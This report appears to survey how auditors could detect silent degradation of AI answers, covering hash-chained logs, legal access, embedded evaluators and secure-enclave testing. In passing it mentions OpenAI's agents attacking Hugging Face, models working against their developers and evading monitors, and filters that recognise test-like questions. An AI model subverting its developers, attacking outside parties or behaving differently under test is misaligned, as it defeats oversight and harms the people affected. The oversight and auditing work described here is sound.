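A provider that controls its own log could rewrite it after a complaint. Hashes, which are short codes that change whenever a file changes, can expose such a change.

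1. The software adds a random number to each new entry e, so that nobody can guess the contents from the hash, and hashes the result: d₄₂ = H(e₄₂).
2. It joins this hash to the previous link in the chain and hashes the pair: c₄₂ = H(c₄₁ ‖ d₄₂), where ‖ means "followed by". Each link therefore depends on every entry before it.
3. At regular intervals, perhaps every night, the provider publishes the newest link somewhere it can't alter, such as a public timestamping service. This is a commitment. It reveals nothing about the entries.
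4. Later, the auditor recalculates the links from the entries she receives and compares the last one with the commitment.

Suppose the provider published c₄₃, which began with 7be2, on the night of March 9. In April, someone edits entry 42 to make it look as if the threshold had stayed at 0.9. The edit changes d₄₂, which changes c₄₂ and then c₄₃. When the auditor recalculates c₄₃, she gets a link beginning with, say, e05c instead of 7be2, so she knows that someone altered the log after March 9.

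She can also check one entry without reading the rest. To check entry 42, she calculates c₄₃ from the entry itself, its random number, the earlier link c₄₁ and the hash d₄₃. The provider can keep the text of entry 43 secret. If the hashes were arranged in a tree instead of a chain, she would need only about 20 of them to check any one entry in a log of a million.

Ojewale and colleagues have released a small open-source program that builds such a chain and reports the first place where it fails to match. They write that replaying the chain can confirm that nobody has altered or shortened the log. But a chain alone can't rule out tampering by the log's owner, who could edit entry 42 and recalculate every later link, or delete the last ten entries and leave a shorter chain that still matches. The outside commitment exposes both changes, and the paper recommends it as a way to strengthen the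 log.

The provider can still edit log entries without leaving a trace until the next commitment, so hourly commitments are better than monthly ones. If the provider lowers the threshold but never records the change as entry 42, the chain links entry 41 to the next one written and shows no fault.

### Looking for entries nobody made

The best protection is for the deployment software to write the log and block any change that has no entry. The people who make changes should not be able to delete entries. An auditor can then check the log against other records.

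An auditor can start checking the log for missing changes by comparing it with the systems that put changes into effect. If the release system shows 412 releases in March and the log covers 405, she should examine the other seven. Some changes may never appear in the release system, so she needs to make the same comparison for every other system that can alter an answer, including the stores of prompts and routing rules and the software that turns features on for chosen accounts.

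She can also compare snapshots. The full configuration on March 1, plus every logged change, should equal the configuration on March 31. This check would miss any change that somebody reversed before the next snapshot, like the four-day length limit, so the snapshots should be frequent. They are small enough for the provider to save one every hour and include its hash in the commitments.

The auditor can check the log more directly by examining live requests. The provider captures the complete text sent to the model, the settings, the filter results and the model used at moments she chooses, and she compares these with what she would expect from the log. A random sample of 300 requests will probably catch an unlogged change that affects 1 percent of them, but to catch rarer changes she should sample requests on the suspect topic or from the suspect type of account.

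Such a capture could have settled an argument about the length limit. According to InfoQ, a Reddit user found that Claude Code's prompt still contained instructions to be brief after Anthropic had announced the limit's removal. The phrases the user quoted, such as "short and concise", differ from the line Anthropic said it had removed, so both may be right.

If other companies are involved, the auditor has to connect their logs. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that each company publish signed references to its log entries, with hashes and version numbers but no confidential content. A bank's record of its chatbot could then point to the exact entry in the model provider's log.

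A provider could still falsify all of these records consistently, but this would require more people to cooperate, and changes to more systems, than leaving out one entry. Hardware attestation could make such falsification even harder.

### Emergencies, staged rollouts and small experiments

Sometimes a provider can't wait for approval. If attackers find a way around a filter, the engineer on duty should be able to tighten it at once. The software can write the log entry immediately, mark it as an emergency and require a second person to review it within, say, 24 hours. If nobody approves the change by then, it should expire. Ojewale and colleagues similarly describe waivers that let staff depart from a normal control for a limited time or purpose. The edit that someone at xAI made to Grok's prompt at 3:15 a.m. in May 2025 would have appeared in such a log as an emergency without an approver.

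A change log needs an entry for each stage of a rollout. In benvanik's logs, the share of hidden reasoning rose from 1.5 percent on March 5 to 25 percent on March 7, 58 percent on March 8 and 100 percent by March 12. A single start date would have been wrong for most of that user's sessions that week. Anthropic's changelog has an April 1 entry for what seems to be the same change.

Experiments on small groups are easier to overlook. Anthropic briefly tested removing Claude Code from the plans of new Pro subscribers, and according to Fortune (2026), its head of growth described a plan change as a test on about 2 percent of new sign-ups. Worse answers for such a small group would barely change the overall average, so auditors need a log that lets them check who was in the group without listing customers. The software can assign accounts by a fixed rule, such as hashing the account number together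 with the experiment's name and choosing the lowest 2 percent of results. An auditor with the rule and an account number can later work out whether that account took part.

Every experiment also needs an end date. Otherwise a provider could give chosen accounts a worse system for years and call it a test.

### How long to keep the records

To reconstruct the conditions behind an old answer, an auditor needs the change log and a short record of the request: its time, the configuration version, the effort level, any experiments and filters that applied, and every model that contributed. The record should include every model because, as InfoQ reports, Claude Code sometimes delegates subtasks to the cheaper Haiku model, which users can see only in detailed logs. The auditor also needs the old weights, in a form the provider can still run. With these, she can run the question many times on the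 old system and compare the results with today's.

Storage costs are a poor reason to delete most of these records. A thousand log entries a day at five kilobytes each come to less than two gigabytes a year. A 500-byte record for each of 100 million monthly requests takes about 50 gigabytes a month.

Conversations are a bigger problem because they contain personal and commercial secrets. Ojewale and colleagues advise keeping metadata instead of raw text where possible. A provider could delete a conversation after a short time but keep a hash of it, made with a random number that it also gives the user. If the user has saved a copy of the conversation, she can later prove that it matches the provider's record, and the auditor can connect it to the settings in force at the time.

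Records have to last until someone investigates. Anthropic published its explanation about seven weeks after the effort change, which was quick compared with most audits. By the time benvanik published his analysis, most of his January logs were gone, so he had little evidence of how the model had worked before the decline. Claude Code lets users set how long to keep session files, and Willison has shown how to raise the setting to 99,999 days. But until April 10, a bug could make the tool ignore the setting in some configurations and delete history older than 30 days.

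Laws set minimum retention periods for some records, but a provider can keep them longer. For a change log, the period should start when a change stops applying, not when somebody makes it. Under a two-year rule that counts from the date of entry, a provider could delete the record of a three-year-old prompt line that still affects today's answers. After a credible complaint, the provider should also keep every record from the period in question until the investigation ends.

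## Legal rights of access and confidentiality terms

A provider can keep every record an auditor could want and still refuse to share any of them. Few outsiders have a legal right to see these records, and the European Commission's right is the broadest. Most other auditors work under a contract with the company they audit, so that company helps decide what they see and what they may publish.

| Legal route | Who can demand records | Records it reaches | Whether its purpose covers hidden degradation |
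|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | The Commission | Descriptions of training and fine-tuning; prompts, filter records, datasets and logs if they bear on a duty in the Act | Only indirectly |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | National authorities | Technical documentation, training data and event logs | Partly, through the duty to stay accurate |
| US consumer protection law | The Federal Trade Commission | Any record relevant to a suspected deception | Yes, if the provider misled its customers |
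| US federal procurement rules | An agency buying a model | System prompts, specifications and evaluations; weights only exceptionally | Only if the weakness is ideological |
| State audit laws | The auditor | Depends on the duties she has to check | Not if those duties concern only catastrophic harm |
| White House accord of September 2026 | Nobody | None specified | Not specified |

### The EU AI Act

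The Act treats general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, separately from the systems that companies build on them. Under Article 53, a model's provider must keep technical documentation and give it to the Commission's AI Office or a national authority on request. Under Annex XI, the documentation must include the training methods, the main design choices, and the type, origin and selection of the training data. Providers of the most powerful models must also describe their tests, their fine-tuning and, where applicable, how the system's software components fit together.

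An auditor would learn only general facts from the Annex XI documentation. A provider could describe how it selected 100,000 fine-tuning examples without handing over any of them. Its description of the software might mention a filter in front of the model, but Annex XI doesn't list thresholds, trigger counts or system prompts among the items to document. Companies that have signed the voluntary code of practice supply their system prompts anyway.

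Article 91 also lets the Commission request any other information it needs to assess whether the provider complies with the Act. If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, through an API or other means, including access to source code. The Commission has been able to enforce these powers since August 2, 2026. It can fine a provider that refuses, or that supplies misleading information, up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

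The Commission could use these powers to obtain a filter log or a fine-tuning dataset, but it has to connect its request to a duty in the Act, and no duty for general-purpose models mentions hidden degradation. The best connection is probably another part of Article 53, which requires a provider to give companies that build on its model enough documentation to understand the model's capabilities and limitations. If a bank builds a programming assistant on a model whose provider silently lowers the reasoning effort for network code, the bank can complain to the AI Office under Article 89 that it wasn't told about a real limitation of what it bought. The provider might reply that effort is a setting of its service and not a limitation of the model, and both readings seem arguable.

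The programmer who uses the bank's assistant can't demand anything under these articles. An academic can't either, unless the Commission appoints her as an expert. Article 78 requires officials and their experts to protect trade secrets, request only the data they strictly need, and delete it when they no longer need it. The Commission could therefore force a provider to drop a hidden rule without the public reading that rule.

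The Act is stricter about high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. These systems must log events automatically, and the provider and the deployer must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. The provider must keep the technical documentation, including a description of relevant changes to the system, for ten years. Article 15 requires the system to remain appropriately accurate throughout its life, so a provider that secretly weakened it for some applicants could be in breach.

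Lawmakers have postponed these duties to December 2, 2027, for most high-risk uses and to August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products. An ordinary chatbot isn't high-risk, so the duties still wouldn't cover the programmer's case. Six months is also a short time to keep event logs, since the provider might have deleted the relevant entries by the time someone complains in the seventh month.

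### US law and government contracts

In the US, consumer protection law probably fits hidden degradation best. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can demand documents when it investigates deceptive business practices. If a company promises that users will always know when a weaker model has answered, the FTC could check that promise against routing rules and logs. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the FTC has opened an industry-wide probe of AI labs. In a lawsuit, a court can also order a company to hand over relevant records. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November over incidents in which the state's attorney general said the company lost control of its systems. Both investigations and lawsuits depend on someone already having grounds for suspicion.

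Illinois SB 315 provides for audits of AI developers from 2028. The records an auditor may read under such a law depend on what she has to check, and states have so far focused on catastrophes. California's SB 53, for example, concerns incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. An auditor checking for such risks would examine a cybersecurity filter to see whether it stops attackers. She could correctly report that it works well even if it also weakens thousands of harmless answers about network code.

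Two California bills introduced in 2025 deal mainly with auditors, but in their original form neither gave an auditor a right to see a prompt, filter setting or dataset that a developer wanted to withhold. SB 813 proposed that the state designate private bodies to certify developers who volunteered, and AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors.

The federal government can also set conditions as a customer. A July 2025 executive order directs agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Developers must not build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Vendors can show compliance by disclosing the system prompt, specifications or evaluations, and agencies should, where practicable, avoid demanding model weights. An agency would have grounds to ask for the prompt if a model gave deliberately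 poor answers about one party's policies, but these rules don't cover poor answers about network code.

The government may not be a neutral auditor. Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman, writing for the think tank FAI, point out that the executive branch evaluates frontier models and also has great power over the companies that make them. Four companies signed Pentagon agreements in 2025 with ceilings of $200 million each, and the executive branch also controls chip export licences and antitrust cases. It has good reason to look for models that secretly favour a company or a foreign power, but little reason to look for models that favour the administration. The argument is about secret loyalty, but it also applies to a model that gives poor answers about an administration's critics. Another version of the essay, FAI's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, suggests placing an independent evaluator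 in the Government Accountability Office, which answers to Congress.

The White House accord is voluntary and creates no right of access. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. The accord is one page long, and Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* notes that it doesn't specify how the reviews should work.

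### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed proposal for voluntary audits. It defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence a reader should have in an audit's conclusion. An auditor needs more access at each higher level.

| Level | Duration and estimated cost | Access most relevant to hidden degradation | What the audit could still miss |
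|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | API access to several versions; ability to switch safety classifiers on and off | Undisclosed systems and any intentional concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Grey-box access; ability to remove and examine every mitigation; samples of logs and training data; staff interviews | Problems in unsampled areas; sophisticated fraud |
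| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access; training data; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any system or decision | Collusion between several parties; compromised monitoring |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs; deployment settings; unannounced inspections | Evasion methods unknown to the system's designers |

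An AAL-1 auditor has enough access to run an ablation test on a known filter. But she can switch off only the classifiers she knows about, and a provider that wanted to hide a routing rule would not disclose it to her. Brundage and colleagues write that audits at the two lower levels are more likely to detect mistakes than deliberate deception. They judged AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible as of January 2026. For now, an auditor who finds no hidden degradation should state that her conclusion assumes the provider disclosed every filter and routing rule.

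Her conclusion can also go out of date quickly. The paper calls this configuration drift, and its examples include new system prompts, looser filters, and routing rules that apply to some users or at certain times of day. It recommends that each audit report state the configuration it covers, and that the assurance lapse or drop to a lower level when that configuration changes materially.

The paper covers four kinds of risk: misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and wider social effects. Deliberately weakening answers isn't among them, but auditors would also verify a company's own safety and security claims. If a company claimed that it always notifies users when a safeguard changes an answer, an auditor could check that claim against the filter records.

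The paper proposes several rules for auditor independence. Auditors' pay shouldn't depend on the result, lead auditors should hold no direct equity in the company, and people should observe a cooling-off period when moving between a company and an auditing firm. Auditing firms should avoid depending on one client. Other industries often limit a single client to 10 or 15 percent of a firm's annual fees, which may be too low for AI because there are few frontier companies. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company has to pay for the audit.

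A company could also use its own auditors, who already work under its security rules. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), Gomez, Buick and colleagues describe a team that reports directly to the board and is meant to have unrestricted access to internal information. Using such a team exposes fewer secrets than hiring an outside firm, but gives outsiders less reason to trust the findings. Brundage and colleagues don't consider such a team independent enough to provide credible assurance on its own. An internal team might still be best placed to notice a routing rule that nobody mentioned to the outside auditor.

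### Embedded evaluators since September 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei pledged to give independent evaluators access like an employee's, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such evaluators are needed mainly because most outside testing had covered the finished model shortly before release, which reveals little about earlier versions or the procedures and controls around the model. Those controls include filters and routing rules, so the lack of information about them also matters for hidden degradation.

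Anthropic and OpenAI then had to agree on terms with the evaluators. Amodei had said that evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control". On October 5, both companies were still seeking strict control over publications, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

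On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had started receiving employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can dispute publicly without revealing the withheld text.

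METR is in the highest of three tiers of evaluators. Those in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, started in the lowest tier.

The limits on customer data could matter most for auditing hidden degradation. Reuters describes customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture as off limits to METR. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* instead lists similar categories as grounds for redaction, which would let METR look for worse answers in real conversations and publish the totals. If Reuters is right, METR couldn't use the historical data that O'Neil relies on and would have to create its own test questions.

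OpenAI announced four assessors on November 16: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company as saying that assessors would receive model checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and technical documentation, depending on their assignment. These materials could contain evidence of hidden degradation, but the published assignments cover whether models work against their developers, whether monitors catch it and how well OpenAI tests for it, not whether OpenAI gives some customers worse answers.

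Six Apollo researchers will work inside OpenAI for four months to test four claims, including that training did not reward models for subverting their developers. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that their access covers only agreed claims, specific models and set periods. Critics quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) objected that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, welcomed the programme and its choice of partners but concluded that the programme fell short of Altman's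 pledge.

In separate work on AI research at Anthropic, METR compared the company's August risk report with a private version and other unpublished data. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's finding that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Someone with only the public report could not have established that. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low.

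### Protecting secrets without hiding the finding

Providers have legitimate reasons to limit what auditors see or publish, and different secrets need different protection.

| Interest | What could go wrong | Suitable arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | An auditor takes training methods to a rival | Non-disclosure terms with penalties; supervised reading room; limits on working for two rivals at once |
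| Users' personal data | Private conversations leak | A small sample chosen by the auditor, with personal details removed; publication of totals only |
| Security of filters | A leaked definition helps attackers | Reading the definition on site; redaction of its wording |
| The auditor's test questions | The provider prepares its system for them | A test environment that the provider can't observe |

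A supervised reading room can be an office at the company or a monitored laptop that doesn't allow copying. Brundage and colleagues compare it with the "clean rooms" used in company mergers, where a separate team reads the other side's secrets and takes no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. Auditing firms can also restrict information internally. METR (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Reuters reports that the companies discussed having employees observe the embedded teams at work. An observer could stop a leak, but might do more harm than good by discouraging other employees from speaking openly.

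For conversations, the auditor needs a sample that is small enough to protect users and that the provider can't select.

1. The provider gives her the number of requests in the period and a hash of the complete list of request numbers.
2. She checks the total against billing records, then draws 400 request numbers at random.
3. The provider removes names and other personal details from those 400 conversations and attaches the settings and filter results for each.
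4. She counts any missing record as a failure unless the provider can explain it.

If 1 percent of the listed records are missing, an auditor who checks a random sample of 400 has a 98 percent chance of finding at least one missing record. If there are 100 million requests, a sample of that size would have her read only 0.0004 percent of the conversations. For a rare topic, she would specify the search used to select the requests.

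Most secrets are in the evidence, so a provider can usually let the auditor publish the finding. The full report would go to the board and perhaps a regulator, and the public would get a shorter version. For the network filter, the public version could state that the success rate on harmless questions fell from 80 to 70 percent from March 9 and that users were not told. That statement would not reveal the classifier, its threshold or the wording of its definition. It would still alert attackers, so the provider could reasonably ask for a short delay while it changes the filter.

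Sometimes a finding is harder to separate from the confidential information behind it. METR, a nonprofit, could publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speedup would help others go faster. This is a plausible reason to keep research methods secret, but it would be a much weaker reason to withhold the fact that customers in one country get worse code.

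### Terms that can ruin an audit

A confidentiality clause can in effect give a provider a veto over publication. Reuters saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. If "confidential" covers everything non-public, the company could block nearly every finding about hidden degradation, because such findings would be based on unpublished prompts, filters or logs. A better contract would list what the provider may redact and let the auditor publish everything else.

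METR's pilot assessment in early 2026 had better publication terms, because no participant could veto the public report. But according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), any participant could leave without public notice before it had approved the use of its non-public information. The report names four participants, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but a fifth could have joined, disliked METR's findings and left without readers knowing. Announcing the participants and the questions at the start would prevent this.

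Redactions are less harmful when the auditor can disclose that they exist and whether they affect her conclusion. METR had the right to do this in its November reports. In the pilot, it mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it acknowledged that this was subjective. Apollo's terms at OpenAI are fairly good in this respect. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. The contract should also name someone to settle disputes, because a provider could call a paragraph a trade secret when the auditor considers it merely embarrassing.

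An auditor who can publish freely still learns little if the provider chooses her evidence. When METR and Redwood Research investigated how OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, they planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but Reuters reports that the work took six days over three visits. The researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. They knew enough about the incident to notice the gaps, but an auditor looking for a filter she has never heard of might not notice that its log was missing.

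Apollo can speak to employees whom OpenAI has approved, and it can suggest others. It can publish what they say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, if an engineer mentioned that accounts in one country get lower reasoning effort, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation, a routing record or its own test before publishing this. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, and an auditor should check such a remark anyway. But it becomes a serious obstacle if OpenAI declines to confirm the remark and the relevant record is outside the agreed scope. Apollo may then report that OpenAI declined and how that limits its conclusions.

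If a company withholds records without good reason, Brundage and colleagues propose that the auditor draw an adverse inference, as existing financial auditing standards allow. An auditor who was denied a filter log, for example, could refuse to certify that there is no hidden degradation and name the missing log as the reason, without having to assume that its absence proves degradation.

Even fair terms can't remove an auditor's fear of losing access. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* acknowledges that companies give it model access and tokens, which it also uses for research and engineering. METR wrote that it set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions in the pilot because it needed good working relationships with the companies. It said it also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly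 defensible nor very relevant. An evaluator with commercial ties could face more pressure. Anthropic is paying its first embedded evaluator, Accenture, directly, and Tom's Guide notes that the two already run a joint business group. More than 200 researchers have signed an open letter from evaluators calling for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

### A pledge and a "system spec"

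Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* starts from the Fable 5 case and proposes a step companies could take immediately, without letting in an auditor. AI companies already publish documents about how they want their models to behave. Anthropic's document, Claude's Constitution, says that Claude should help as well as it can or make clear where it is failing to. The silent safeguard plausibly contradicted this without any change to the document, because the document describes the aims of training and Anthropic applied the safeguard at run time.

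Forethought first proposes that companies publicly pledge not to use undisclosed interventions that degrade or alter answers under certain conditions. The pledge should also set a standard for how prominently companies announce the interventions they do disclose, so that none appears only deep in a system card. The second proposal is a "system spec", a document describing how the whole deployed system behaves, including its filters and run-time changes. A company could instead declare that its existing document applies equally to the model and to every product built around it. Third, Forethought proposes that employees treat a hidden intervention as a reason to blow the whistle, as they might if the company violated its published rules for the model.

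This proposal addresses hidden degradation more directly than any other proposal or rule considered here. It is also inexpensive and exposes no trade secrets. Forethought calls the protection "rather weak" because outsiders couldn't verify it, and expects third-party verification to follow. But if a company broke its public promise, customers, journalists and the FTC would have a specific breach to pursue.

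A pledge against "undisclosed" interventions should promise notice with every affected answer. Otherwise, a company that published only a general policy, as Anthropic did for Fable 5, could claim to have kept the pledge without telling users which answers it had weakened. The pledge should also cover fine-tuning, because a company could otherwise train the model to give the same weakened answers and truthfully deny any run-time intervention.

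A whistleblower could reveal a rule that the provider left out of every record it showed an auditor, since someone had to write and deploy it. But employees who speak up take a considerable risk. OpenAI fired three people in October for what it said were violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), which OpenAI disputes. SB 53 protects some employees who report catastrophic risks or violations of that law, but reports of weaker answers about network code would rarely qualify. A company that made the pledge could name an outside body to which any employee may report a hidden intervention, and exempt such reports from its confidentiality agreements.

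## Secure enclaves and proof of what is running

An auditor who runs an ablation test on a provider's computers has to trust that they are running what the provider says they are. She also reveals her test questions, which the provider could use to prepare its system. If she runs the test on her own computers instead, the provider has to trust her with the model's weights. Both sides can place some of this trust in the hardware instead by using a secure enclave, an isolated computing environment whose contents even the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read or alter.

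### How an enclave works

The operator of an ordinary server can read everything in its memory. When an enclave starts, the processor creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) explains that the key stays in dedicated hardware, where no software can read it, and that the processor destroys the key when the enclave stops.

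The processor also measures the software, which means it hashes the code loaded into the enclave. Each layer, from the firmware up to the application, hashes the next before starting it, so the measurements cover the whole stack.

The outside parties then need evidence that the measurement is real. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a signing key from them. On request, it signs a report:

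report = Sign(m, pk, nonce)

Here m is the measurement, and pk is a public key the enclave has just created. The matching private key never leaves the enclave. The nonce is a random number that the verifier chooses, so that nobody can answer with an old report. The signed report is called a remote attestation. The manufacturer publishes certificates for its chips, so anyone can check that a genuine chip signed the report.

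If the signature, the nonce and m are all correct, the provider encrypts its model and sends the decryption key encrypted with pk, so only this enclave can recover the key. If m is wrong, the provider sends nothing. The auditor makes the same checks before sending her questions.

A measurement is useful to an auditor only if she knows which software produces it. If the software is open source and set up so that everyone who builds it gets an identical file, she can build it herself and compare its hash with the measurement. She also has to check that the software has no back door. If remote login is switched on, for example, an administrator could change the program after the chip has signed the report.

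### One audit, step by step

Suppose an auditor suspects that the network-security filter in the programmer's chatbot is weakening harmless answers. She has written 600 tasks on network code and 600 on database code. She wants to keep the tasks hidden from the provider, which doesn't want to show her the weights, the system prompt or the filter's definition.

1. They agree on a test program, and both read its code.
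2. A cloud company that neither of them controls starts an enclave with that program. Each side checks the attestation.
3. The provider sends the encrypted weights, system prompt, filter and filter settings. The program hashes each file.
4. The auditor sends her encrypted tasks, with automatic tests that check whether each answer works.
5. The program runs every task with the filter and without it, 2,400 runs in all. It calculates the change in the success rate on each topic.
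6. The enclave releases the two changes and the file hashes in a signed statement, then shuts down.

Suppose the filter lowers the success rate by 9.5 points on network code and 0.5 on database code. If the filtered and unfiltered answers disagree on a fifth of the tasks, each figure has a margin of error of about 3.5 points, so the network drop is real but the database drop could be chance.

| Who | What they learn | What stays hidden from them |
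|---|---|---|
| Auditor | The two changes, the file hashes and the test program | The weights, the prompt, the filter's definition and every individual answer |
| Provider | The two changes, the number of tasks and the test program | The tasks and the answers |
| Anyone who sees the signed statement | That this program produced these changes from files with these hashes | Everything else, including whether users get those files |

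Even the score changes can leak secrets. If the auditor could submit one task at a time, each result would reveal whether the filter had altered that answer, and after thousands of runs she could map what the filter catches. The program should therefore require a minimum number of tasks and limit the number of runs. It should also round its results, because someone could write the program to hide part of a secret in the last digits of a score. Ten free digits can carry about 33 bits, while rounding to half a point leaves 401 possible values between −100 and 100, or less than 9 bits.

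An enclave makes some triggers easier to test. The program can label the same 600 tasks as coming from accounts in different countries, so the auditor doesn't have to open accounts there. But the filter still processes the questions inside the enclave, so a provider could build one that recognises test-like questions and doesn't act on them, even if its staff never see the questions.

The auditor also has to know what to switch off. If fine-tuning caused the weakness, removing the filter will make no difference, and she will need the provider to load an earlier checkpoint.

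### From a prototype to Gemini

One of three notable trials, at the University of Cambridge, was slow and used a small model. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) ran a compressed 8-billion-parameter Llama model in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which had no GPU, and gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. It wrote 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on an ordinary GPU. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the GPU's $0.12. (The paper's introduction gives a multiple of 21.7, which matches its figures for an ordinary processor with no enclave.) Most of the slowdown came from the lack of a GPU, since the model wrote only 2.04 tokens a second on the same number of processor cores outside the enclave.

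At that speed, the example's 2,400 answers, at 500 tokens each, would take about seven and a half days but cost only about $70.

OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops software for working with other organisations' private data, tested an enclave with a GPU in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (then called the AI Safety Institute). *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes this as a small-scale test of the procedure. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a biology dataset stood in for the institute's secret tests. Writing and approving the evaluation took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on one call, including 1 minute and 11 seconds for the computers to move the files, run the test and return the result.

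In 2026, two outside bodies used an enclave to test Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with real confidential material, as Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced on August 27 in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. The evaluators were the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute. AVERI used safety prompts that no model had ever processed, from a reserve set held by the benchmark organisation MLCommons. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the responses.

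The model's full answers left the enclave in encrypted form. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that only AVERI decrypted and graded the answers from its run. An auditor looking for hidden degradation might prefer full answers to scores alone, because she could see how the answers had become worse, but the provider would reveal more about its model.

Trask and colleagues acknowledge three weaknesses in the pilot. Replacing all of Google's private code with open-source functions would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI accepted some code that it couldn't inspect. Outsiders couldn't build an identical copy of the operating system, because the build uses private signing keys. Google's own service both signed and verified the attestation.

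The usual argument for enclaves is that the cloud company and the chip maker would have to collude to cheat. In this pilot, Google was both the company under test and the cloud company, and it helped verify the evidence. That was reasonable for protecting test questions in a partnership, but an auditor who suspects deliberate concealment should ask for another company's cloud and verify the attestation herself.

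### Running larger models in an enclave

Enclaves on recent GPUs add much less overhead than the Amazon prototype. In *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), Chrapek and Copik measured 4 to 8 percent lower throughput on NVIDIA's H100, and the loss shrank with larger batches and longer inputs. *EnclaveX* (2026) found the same pattern on the newer H200.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) has the most detailed measurements. Asad and Grunseid ran the same models on the same eight-GPU machine with the protection on and off. They work for Confidential.ai, so they may have a commercial interest in finding little difference.

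| Workload | Loss of speed with protection on |
|---|---|
| 229-billion-parameter model, four GPUs, tuned | About 1.5% |
| The same model, eight GPUs, tuned | About 3% |
| Common serving software without tuning | 30 to 40% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10 to 13% |

Most of the avoidable loss comes from how the processor sends instructions to the GPU. Each one passes through an encrypted channel, which adds about 12 microseconds. In a synthetic test with about 181 instructions per step, protection made the step take 2.41 times as long when the processor sent them individually, but only 1.04 times as long when it sent them as one bundle. A provider could reasonably refuse to slow down its whole service by 35 percent, but would have little reason to refuse over a 3 percent loss.

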